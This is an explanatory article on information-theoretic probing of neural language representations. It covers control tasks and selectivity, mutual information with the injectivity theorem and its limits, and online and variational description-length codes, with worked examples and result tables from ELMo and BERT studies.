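# Information-theoretic probing of neural networks: mutual information and description length

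## Probes, control tasks and the measurement of information

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's internal vectors carry. A network that processes language turns each word into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and computes a new vector at every layer. People can't read these numbers directly. To test whether they carry, say, a word's part of speech, a researcher trains a small second model, called a probe, to predict the part of speech from the numbers alone. If the probe predicts well, the researcher usually concludes that the network has learned something about parts of speech.

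In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) identifies two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, as perhaps the first examples of probing. These studies predicted grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors. Within three years researchers had applied the idea to translation systems, sentence encoders and computer vision models. Accuracies were often high, but they were hard to interpret. In 2020 two groups tried to fix this by measuring probing results in bits, the unit of information theory. Their measures are based on different views of what a probe is for, and the difference matters for any claim that a model "represents" a concept.

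### How a probe works

The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, and its spelling does not show which. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses the sentences "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". "Love" is a noun in both, but it is the subject of the first and the object of the second, and "blind" changes from an adjective to a verb. A probe given only the vector for "love" can reliably identify the word's part of speech and grammatical role only if that vector also contains information about the neighbouring words.

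A representation, written R, is the vector that the network computes for a word at a given layer. The label, written T, is the value that the probe has to predict, such as noun or verb. A word type is an entry in the vocabulary, such as "love", and a token is one occurrence of a type in a text, so the two sentences contain two tokens of the type "love".

To build a probe, a researcher freezes a trained network's weights, runs a hand-tagged corpus through the network, and stores one vector per token together with its tag. She then trains a classifier, the probe, to predict the tags from the vectors. The probe's accuracy is the fraction of tokens it tags correctly in sentences it did not see in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, a 2018 language model, and the Penn Treebank, a standard English corpus with 45 part-of-speech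 tags and 39,832 training sentences.

The classifier itself is usually very simple. A linear probe multiplies the vector h by a matrix, adds a constant for each tag, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$q(t\mid h)=\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b)_t$$

A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, puts one or more hidden layers in between. With one hidden layer it computes

$$q(t\mid h)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,g(W_1h)\big)_t$$

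where g replaces negative numbers by zero. The linear probe can only use distinctions that show up as directions in the vector space, whereas the MLP can combine features in more complicated ways. Both have had defenders. Advocates of linear probes want to find information that is easy to get at, and advocates of MLPs reply that a network may well store useful properties non-linearly.

### Why a high accuracy is ambiguous

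Belinkov gives the example of a probe scoring 87.8% to argue that a score means little on its own. Researchers have taken good scores as evidence of the "quality" of a representation, or of the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in it, often without defining these terms. They have taken poor scores as evidence that the probed property is missing, or at least unusable.

For part-of-speech tagging, the obvious baseline is a lookup table that ignores context and gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) reports that such a table gets 89.9% accuracy on the Penn Treebank. Zhang and Bowman also probed an untrained network with random weights and got 93.8%, only about three points below their best trained language model. With 1% of the probe's training data, the untrained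 network fell to 74.5%, while the best trained one stayed near 95%.

A network with random weights has learned nothing about grammar, so much of a probe's accuracy on its representations must come from what the probe itself learns. The random weights scramble the input without destroying it, and a probe with enough examples can recover which words are near each other and memorise the tags that go with them. When any probe reaches high accuracy, Hewitt and Liang ask, does the representation encode linguistic structure, "or has the probe just learned the task?" They add that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses nothing of the input.

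### Control tasks and selectivity

To address this, they measured how much a probe can learn when there is no linguistic structure to find. The procedure for part-of-speech tagging is as follows.

1. For every word type in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, using the frequencies that the tags have in the real corpus. "Love" might come out as a preposition.
2. Relabel the corpus. Every token gets the random tag of its type, whatever the sentence, so "love" is now a preposition everywhere.
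3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same vectors, with the random tags as labels, and measure its accuracy on held-out text.
4. Subtract this control accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags did not exist when the network was trained, so the network cannot have learned them. A probe that predicts them well must have memorised each word's tag. It can do this only for words in the probe's training data, so its accuracy is limited to the share of held-out tokens whose word type appeared there, plus any correct guesses on the rest. On this view, a good probe scores high on the real task and low on the control task.

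Hewitt and Liang built a second control for dependency edges, where the probe must find the word that a given word grammatically depends on. The control randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The probes on this task score pairs of vectors, and a bilinear probe takes the place of the linear one. Here are their main accuracies, in per cent, for the first layer of ELMo on the development set.

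| Task | Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The first two rows show the main result. The linear probe and the large MLP are almost equally accurate on real tags but more than twenty points apart on random tags, so the MLP had a large capacity for memorising that could not be seen from its accuracy on real tags. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered that accuracy by only a tenth of a point and nearly quadrupled its selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time,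 but it did not help here. With 40% dropout, the large MLP's selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe is more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity is lower (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses it to get the higher accuracy.

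This is plausible, but it also points to a weakness in the method. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the linear probe's control accuracy on each set of vectors: 75.7% for an untrained network, 71.2% for ELMo's first layer and 65.2% for its second. Only the vectors differ between the three cases. So it is not quite right that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself", since the score also depends on how easily a word can be identified from its vector. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had the same problem. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

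The extreme case is ELMo's bottom layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) reports that an MLP with two hidden layers scored 96.3% there on random tags and 93.7% on real ones. The random tags are easier because the word type alone determines them, whereas a real tag sometimes depends on the sentence.

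Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks for this reason. A control task removes the language's ambiguity, and its best possible solution is a lookup table with no learned parameters. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning words is part of knowing a language. These are good arguments against choosing whichever probe has the highest selectivity, and Hewitt and Liang allowed that an MLP may be the better choice for dependency edges, where it found real structure that the bilinear probe missed. The arguments are much weaker against the table's finding that two probes with equal accuracy can differ greatly in what they can memorise.

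Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the random-tag control task to a part-of-speech corpus of African languages, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy. According to the survey, high selectivity means that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. But a difference between two accuracies cannot establish this when the control score depends partly on the vectors.

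Belinkov noted that it is less obvious what to randomise outside word-level properties. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers one answer. It uses probes on internal states from a language model's written-out reasoning to predict whether "patching" a state into another run of the model will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control. On average their AUROC was higher by 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and by 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B. An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect ranking.

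### From accuracy to bits

Selectivity creates a tuning problem. In a post about her work with Titov, Voita (2020) points out that if researchers adjust a probe until it does badly on one control task, they cannot know whether the same settings are reasonable for other tasks. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it gives the same credit to a probe that assigns the right tag a probability of 51% as to one that assigns it 99%. Information theory offers a finer measure, which requires four definitions.

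The entropy of the label is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the representation:

$$H(T)=-\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

A tag drawn from four equally likely options, such as noun, verb, adjective and adverb, carries 2 bits of information because it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify it. The suit of a playing card, the example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Information Theory*, also has four equally likely options and so carries 2 bits. Uneven frequencies lower the figure. Sixteen equally likely tags would carry 4 bits, but the sixteen tags in the English corpus that Pimentel and colleagues used carry 3.61.

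Conditional entropy, H(T|R), is the average uncertainty about the tag that remains once the representation is known. Suppose the vector always narrows the four tags to two equally likely ones, either noun and verb or adjective and adverb. One yes-or-no question is then enough to identify the tag, so H(T|R) is 1 bit.

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the number of bits that the representation supplies about the label:

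$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)=2-1=1\ \text{bit}$$

All three quantities refer to the true probabilities, which nobody knows. They describe a reader with unlimited data and computation. A real probe has only its own estimate, q, and what one can measure is its cross-entropy:

$$H_q(T\mid R)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(t\mid r)\right]$$

In practice, this means averaging the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct tag for each held-out token. In the example, a probe that gives one half to each remaining tag has a loss of 1 bit per label. A second probe that always gives three quarters to one of the two tags and a quarter to the other has a loss of 0.42 bits when the favoured tag is correct and 2 bits when the other one is, or 1.21 bits on average. Both probes are right half the time, so accuracy does not distinguish them.

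The extra 0.21 bits are the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the amount that wrong probabilities add to the cross-entropy. This divergence is never negative, so apart from sampling error the cross-entropy never falls below the true remaining uncertainty. Subtracting the second probe's cross-entropy from the entropy of the label therefore gives an estimate of 0.79 bits, although the representation contains 1 bit of information about the label.

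Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rearrange these terms to show where Hewitt and Liang's question reappears:

$$H_q(T\mid R)=H(T)-I(T;R)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Because the entropy H(T) is the same for every representation, a low cross-entropy can come from a representation that supplies a lot of information or from a probe that closely fits the true probabilities. In the example, a score of 1.21 bits could come from a representation that supplies 1 bit and a slightly inaccurate probe, or from one that supplies 0.79 bits and a perfect probe. Measuring in bits makes this ambiguity precise but does not remove it, and the two 2020 proposals respond to it differently.

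Pimentel and colleagues proposed that probing should estimate the mutual information I(T;R). They therefore recommended using the best-performing probe available, since its cross-entropy comes closest to the true remaining uncertainty. Voita and Titov proposed measuring the codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations but not the trained probe.

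## Mutual information and why it cannot tell invertible representations apart

Pimentel and colleagues advised using the best-performing probe, and based this advice on a lower bound for the mutual information between label and representation. They also proved that this mutual information is the same for every representation from which the input can be recovered. If most networks produce such representations, mutual information can't show that one of them has learned more about language than another.

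### Why the best probe gives the tightest bound

The derivation starts from the conditional entropy. Multiplying and dividing the true probability p by the probe's probability q inside the logarithm changes nothing, but it splits the expression in two:

$$H(T\mid R)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(t\mid r)\right]=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(t\mid r)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(t\mid r)}{q(t\mid r)}\right]$$

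The term with q alone is the probe's cross-entropy. The term with the ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the representations:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{r}\sum_t p(t\mid r)\log_2\frac{p(t\mid r)}{q(t\mid r)}$$

Since this is never negative, substituting into the definition of mutual information gives

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\;\geq\;H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

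A researcher can estimate the right side of the inequality from data, and the estimate falls short of the mutual information by exactly the KL term. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy on new text therefore gives the best estimate, however large the probe is. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 multi-layer perceptrons for each estimate, varying settings such as depth, width and dropout, and kept the one that did best on validation data.

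This contradicts the usual advice to prefer simple probes. It also led them to call Hewitt and Liang's question, whether the representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has just learned the task, "a false dichotomy". A probe can't predict a tag from a vector that has no information about that tag. They argued that learning the task and finding the structure are the same in information-theoretic terms.

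Zhu and Rudzicz replied that the dichotomy is valid, because the mutual information and the KL divergence are separate terms in the equation and correspond to Hewitt and Liang's two explanations. They recommended choosing probes by comparison with a control. The control can randomise the labels, as in selectivity, or replace the representation with a poorer one, as in the "gain" of Pimentel and colleagues. They showed that if both measures use cross-entropy, their errors have nearly the same form: the KL divergence of the real probe minus that of the control probe.

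*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that the two are fully equivalent only under idealised randomisation. This strong condition requires the random labels to be independent of the vectors, but Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the word type, which the vectors often reveal.

The experimental support is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz trained part-of-speech probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They called this high agreement because they found similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18, when they compared accuracy-based and cross-entropy-based rankings for the same criterion. But all of these correlations are low, so choosing a probe by selectivity would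 often give a different probe from choosing by gain.

### The theorem

The proof needs one standard result, the data-processing inequality. For any function f,

$$I(T;R)\geq I(T;f(R))$$

In words, processing a representation can't add information about the label. Anyone who has R can compute f(R), so having both is no better than having R alone. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

$$I(T;R)=I(T;R,f(R))=I(T;f(R))+I(T;R\mid f(R))$$

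and the last term, which is what R adds for someone who already has f(R), is never negative.

Now let S be the sentence and let f be the network, so that R = f(S). The inequality says that R has at most as much information about the label as S does. Suppose that f is injective, meaning that it never sends two different sentences to the same representation. Then there is an inverse function that turns R back into S, and the inequality applies to this function too:

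$$I(T;S)\;\geq\;I(T;f(S))\;\geq\;I\big(T;f^{-1}(f(S))\big)=I(T;S)$$

The first and last quantities are the same, so all of them are equal. The representation therefore has exactly as much information about the label as the raw sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues were probing BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, but the proof uses no property of BERT except injectivity, and it works for any label.

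For example, let x₁ and x₂ be two fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and let the label T be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. Representation A stores x₁ and x₂, and representation B stores x₁ and T.

| x₁ | x₂ | Label T | A = (x₁, x₂) | B = (x₁, x₁ XOR x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
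| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit. Both representations determine the label completely, so both have 1 bit of information about it. B's second coordinate gives the label directly, while in A the label has to be computed from two coordinates, which a linear probe can't do. Mutual information is the same for A and B because it allows unlimited computation, and either representation can be converted into the other.

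The same goes for trained and untrained networks. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that transformers are injective with probability one when their weights are random real numbers. If training preserves this property, a trained transformer and an untrained one have equal mutual information with every label. If both of Zhang and Bowman's networks were injective, the gap of about twenty points between the untrained and the trained one, for probes with little training data, did not reflect any difference in mutual information.

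This also complicates Zhu and Rudzicz's reading of the equation, in which a low KL divergence is a sign that the probe has learned the task. H(T) and I(T;R) are the same for any two injective networks, so any difference in cross-entropy must come from the KL term. That term also depends on how the network arranges its information, since a probe with limited data will fit B much better than A. The effect of training therefore appears in the term that counts as error under the mutual-information view.

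Other uses of powerful probes have the same problem. Sutter and colleagues used learned maps to match language models' internal states to the steps of a simple algorithm. With a sufficiently complex non-linear map, they got a perfect match even for randomly initialised models, which could not do the task. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) applies an invertible transformation to a model's activations to improve its factual judgements across languages. The theorem implies that such a transformation neither adds nor removes information, so the paper attributes the improvement to a change in the activations' orientation.

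### Do two inputs ever collide?

This argument depends on the network being injective. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two word occurrences, in any sentences, get the same BERT vector. They called the assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so even vectors drawn at random would never coincide. This doesn't prove that BERT is injective, because a network that gave every sentence the same vector would also have countably many inputs and uncountably many vectors available. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that attention and normalisation can lose information by mapping different continuous inputs to the same output, although a model may still keep every text in a finite set distinct.

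*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof of invertibility for a large class of models, decoder-only transformers such as GPT-2 and Llama. In these models, the vector at each position depends only on the token there (a word or piece of a word) and the tokens before it. The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-position vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. A set of measure zero is like a line drawn on a sheet of paper, which a randomly thrown dart has zero probability of hitting exactly.

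So it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If they differ in their last token, we can choose weights that pass that token's vector straight through the network. If they differ earlier, we can choose weights that make an attention head copy the first token that differs. Therefore, randomly drawn weights separate the two prompts with probability one. A finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length allow only finitely many pairs, so the same holds for all pairs at once. It also holds after training by gradient descent, because a gradient step can't map a region of weights with positive volume to a set of measure zero.

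The proof assumes analytic activation functions, initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, a finite number of training steps, and exact real arithmetic. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) adds that the formal argument doesn't cover networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, or training that uses gradient clipping or low precision. Clipping and low precision are common, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover most real training runs.

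The experiments partly fill this gap. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and computer code through several models and compared about 5 billion pairs of last-position vectors without finding a collision. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together and appended every possible next token to each. This produced more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, and they again found no collisions.

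They also recovered prompts exactly with an algorithm called SipIt, which works from left to right. Given the tokens found so far, it tries candidates for the next position until one reproduces the observed vector. SipIt recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search method to recover 97.5% of 10-token prompts from the same model's last layer. They also tested SipIt, which recovered all the prompts they tried it on. Both methods need the model's weights and the vectors at every position. Recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method for it to future work.

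The result may extend to a model's outputs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that the probabilities a decoder-only model assigns to the next token also identify the prompt. If the proof holds, these probabilities contain as much information about the prompt's grammar as any layer of the model.

### What escapes the theorem

Computers round numbers, and Pimentel and colleagues said that they ignored this. Moderate rounding seems to do little harm. von Strauss rounded the last-position vectors of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found no collisions at 8 bits per number, but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits. Some unusual prompts cause problems even at ordinary precision. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts containing a long run of ones with prompts whose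 run was one digit longer. In Gemma 7B, the two final vectors were almost indistinguishable at machine precision after about 50 digits. For inputs like these, a representation may lose information that the text contains.

The theorem also applies only to whole representations. A single neuron or subspace is a function of the full vector, but not necessarily an injective one, so the data-processing inequality gives only an upper limit on its information. In the XOR example, mutual information does distinguish A from B when each coordinate is measured alone, because either coordinate of A has 0 bits of information about the label, while the second coordinate of B has the full bit. With exact real numbers, one neuron could in theory identify the whole input, but a 16-bit neuron has at most 65,536 values, far fewer than the number of possible prompts.

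Word vectors that ignore context are not invertible either, because "love" has the same vector in every sentence and nobody can recover the sentence from it. Many individual layers of image networks are also not invertible. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tried to reconstruct the small image patches that convolutional layers take as input. In seven of nine networks, the share of variance they could recover fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. These figures do not measure mutual information, because the decoders were restricted, but narrow layers and ReLU activations do discard some of their input.

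The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues covers decoder-only models, not BERT, whose vector for a word depends on the words on both sides. We still have to assume that BERT's vectors are unique, though this is plausible. The difference also matters for probing, because in a decoder-only model the vector for "blind" in "greed can blind love" depends only on the first three words. Injectivity therefore makes it equivalent to those three words, not to the whole sentence.

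### Control functions and the eleven-language experiment

Having proved that BERT adds nothing to the sentence, Pimentel and colleagues asked how much it adds to a poorer representation. They defined a control function c, which takes the BERT vector and throws part of its information away. The gain is what the full vector has beyond the reduced one:

$$\mathcal{G}=I(T;R)-I(T;c(R))=H(T\mid c(R))-H(T\mid R)$$

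Their control functions remove the context. In theory, c maps a vector to its word and then maps that word to a fixed vector. In practice, the researchers started from the word itself and looked up its fixed vector. They used fastText vectors, which are learned from large amounts of text, and one-hot vectors, which only identify the word. They estimated the gain by training one probe on BERT and another on the fixed vectors, then subtracting the BERT probe's cross-entropy from the other probe's.

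They applied this to multilingual BERT in eleven languages. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling, where the probe takes the vectors of a word and of the word it depends on and predicts the relation between them, such as subject or object. The table gives BERT's estimated gain over fastText in bits and, in brackets, as a percentage of the label's entropy.

| Language | Part of speech | Dependency labels |
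|---|---|---|
| Basque | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Czech | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Indonesian | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
| Korean | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Turkish | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |
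| Urdu | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |

Multilingual BERT beat fastText on part-of-speech tagging in only five languages, and by less than 9% in each. It beat fastText on dependency labeling in every language, but by at most about 12%. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline, and that part-of-speech tagging is a poor test because most words are not very ambiguous.

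The percentages make the gains look smaller than they are, because their denominator includes uncertainty that knowing the word already removes. For English dependency labels, the fastText probe left 1.00 bit of uncertainty and the BERT probe left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty left by the fastText probe.

The negative figures can't be true gains. If the BERT vector identifies the word, then the fixed vector is a function of it, and the data-processing inequality rules out a negative gain. What the experiment measured is

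$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{estimated}}=\mathcal{G}+\mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{BERT}}$$

where each KL term is the error of one probe. A negative result means that the BERT probe was further from the true probabilities than the fastText probe. In Turkish, leaving sampling error aside, its error must have been larger by at least 0.13 bits. Errors can also inflate a gain, and one of that size would be enough to produce the positive results for Czech and Urdu.

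The one-hot vectors show how large these errors can get. As long as every word has its own vector, fastText and one-hot vectors both identify the word and nothing else, so they have the same mutual information with the tag. But in Turkish, the fastText probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the tag and the one-hot probe left 0.88. This is probably because fastText gives similar vectors to related words, which lets a probe generalise to words that are rare or missing in its training data. With one-hot vectors, the probe must learn each word separately. Under the theorem, the whole 0.65-bit difference is estimation error, but it reflects a real and useful difference between the two representations.

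With perfect probes, such differences would disappear, because the gain would equal I(T;S|W), the information that the sentence S gives about the tag T once the word W is known. This quantity is a property of the language, such as Turkish or English, and would be the same for every injective network. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations".

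They therefore ended by asking for a measure of how easy information is to extract. They doubted that counting a probe's layers would be enough, since even a network with one hidden layer can approximate very complicated functions if it is wide enough. They suggested that a better representation should make its probe easier to learn, but left others to turn this into a definition.

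## Description length as a measure of how easily labels are extracted

Codelength quantifies the idea that a better representation makes its probe easier to learn. Voita and Titov count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who must also learn the probe. The code is short only if a probe can learn the labels from a few examples or with a simple rule.

### Alice, Bob and the online code

Alice has n representations and their labels. Bob has the same representations without the labels, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If there are K possible labels, she can send each one in log₂ K bits without learning anything. This is the uniform code. If she and Bob shared a trained probe q, she could use its predictions instead, and the labels would cost

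$$-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log_2 q(t_j\mid r_j)$$

bits, where r_j is the j-th representation and t_j its label. This is the probe's cross-entropy summed over all the labels. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the count must include the cost of getting it to him.

The online code does this without sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's architecture, its random seed and the training algorithm. They then proceed as follows.

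1. Alice sends the first block of labels with the uniform code.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on all the labels sent so far. They use the same seed and algorithm, so they get the same probe.
3. Alice encodes the next block with this probe, and Bob decodes it.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label.

If the blocks end at n₁ < n₂ < … < n_S = n, and q_i is the probe trained on the first n_i labels, the codelength is

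$$L_{\text{online}}=n_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=n_i+1}^{n_{i+1}}\log_2 q_i(t_j\mid r_j)$$

Here is an example with 1,000 binary labels and two representations, A and B.

| Block | Labels already sent | A, bits per label | B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Next 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Next 200 | 200 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Last 600 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total bits | | 330 | 510 |

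Suppose that probes trained on all 1,000 labels do equally well on A and B. The description length is still 180 bits longer for B because its probe needs more examples to reach the same score.

### The variational code

The variational code puts the weights into the message. Sending every weight at full precision would be very wasteful, so training produces a probability distribution β over the weights instead of a single value for each. Alice and Bob also agree on a prior distribution α. The codelength is

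$$L_{\text{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log_2 q_\theta(t_j\mid r_j)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to send the weights, and the second is the average number needed to send the labels. A weight that can vary a lot without hurting the predictions takes few bits, because Alice can send it at low precision. Training minimises the sum, so it makes the probe more complicated only if this saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weights. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours removing whole neurons, so their probes shrank during training.

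### Why an invertible map changes the codelength

Mutual information still sets a limit, since no code can use fewer than H(T|R) bits per label on average. Applying an invertible map to R does not change this minimum, but it can change how many more bits a practical code uses.

In the XOR example, one representation stores two coin flips, and the other stores the first flip and the label itself. With the second representation, a linear probe soon finds the coordinate that holds the label, and the remaining labels take almost no bits to send. A linear probe on the two raw flips never does better than guessing, so sending 1,000 labels takes about 1,000 bits. An MLP could learn the rule from the raw flips, but Alice needs more bits per label until it does.

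Mutual information does not account for the difficulty of converting one representation into the other, but Bob has to learn that conversion from the labels he receives. If he and Alice built the conversion into the probe beforehand, the difference in codelength would disappear. Codelength therefore depends on both the representation and the particular learner.

### The experiments on ELMo

Voita and Titov first measured codelengths for part-of-speech tags and for control tags, which are random but fixed for each word type. They used 950,028 training labels from the Penn Treebank and an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The uniform code would need about 5,100 kilobits for these labels. Each table cell gives the result for real tags, then for control tags.

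| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0, ELMo's bottom layer, the probe is more accurate on the control tags than on the real tags, but the online code for the control tags is 75% longer because the probe has to learn them word by word. At layer 1, the control code is more than five times as long as the code for the real tags.

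The code length for the control task also more than doubles from layer 0 to layer 2, so control task results depend partly on the vectors being probed, whether they are measured in bits or by accuracy.

The pruned probes were also larger for control tags than for real tags. On real tags, training left between 33 and 75 of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer. On control tags, it left 214 and 137 units in the two hidden layers of the probe for layer 0, 272 and 260 for layer 1, and 308 and 481 for layer 2.

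Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings, using one or two hidden layers and between 50 and 1,000 units per layer. At layer 0, the control tags had higher accuracy than the real tags in eight settings but a longer code in all ten. The online code for real tags stayed between 163 and 173 kilobits, while the control code ranged from 275 to 438. All ten probes were MLPs, so the experiment doesn't show that a different kind of probe would also need a longer code for the control tags. Codelength also ranked layers 1 and 2 the same way for five random seeds, but the order by accuracy changed with the seed because the two values were so close.

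A second experiment compared trained ELMo with a version whose weights above layer 0 were random. It covered seven tasks, including labelling phrases (constituents), finding names, and deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). These are the online codelengths in kilobits.

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1, trained | Layer 1, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 192 | 294 |
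| Constituents | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Dependencies | 175 | 74 | 106 |
| Named entities | 40 | 27 | 35 |
| Semantic roles | 381 | 212 | 365 |
| Coreference | 60 | 51 | 65 |
| Relation classification | 15.9 | 8.8 | 11.8 |

Across two upper layers and two codes, the trained representation has the shorter code in 27 of 28 comparisons with the untrained one. The exception is the variational code for coreference at layer 2, which is 56.8 kilobits for the trained network and 54.3 for the untrained one. The online code gives the opposite order, with 55 kilobits for the trained network and 65 for the untrained one.

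The measured effect of training depends on whether code lengths are compared as ratios or in bits. Voita and Titov report that context helps the untrained network at most half as much as the trained one. For part of speech, this holds for the online compression ratios (the uniform code length divided by the online code length), which are 24.5 for layer 0, 38.5 for the untrained layer 1 and 58.8 for the trained layer 1. In bits, however, the code is 270 kilobits shorter for the trained layer than for layer 0 and 168 kilobits shorter for the untrained layer, about 62% of the trained layer's reduction.

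### Rankings can reverse as the dataset grows

Codelength depends on the size of the dataset. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) plots a probe's loss on new examples against the number of labels it has trained on. Codelength is the area under this curve up to n labels. If the curves for two representations cross, the representation with the shorter codelength can change as n grows.

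The inputs in their theoretical example are strings of d bits. A hidden rule selects some of the bits, and the label is their parity: 1 if an odd number of them are ones, and 0 otherwise. One representation is the label, flipped with a fixed probability below one half. A probe can use it immediately but never improves. The other is the raw string, which is useless at first, but after d linearly independent examples a probe can solve for the rule exactly and make no more mistakes.

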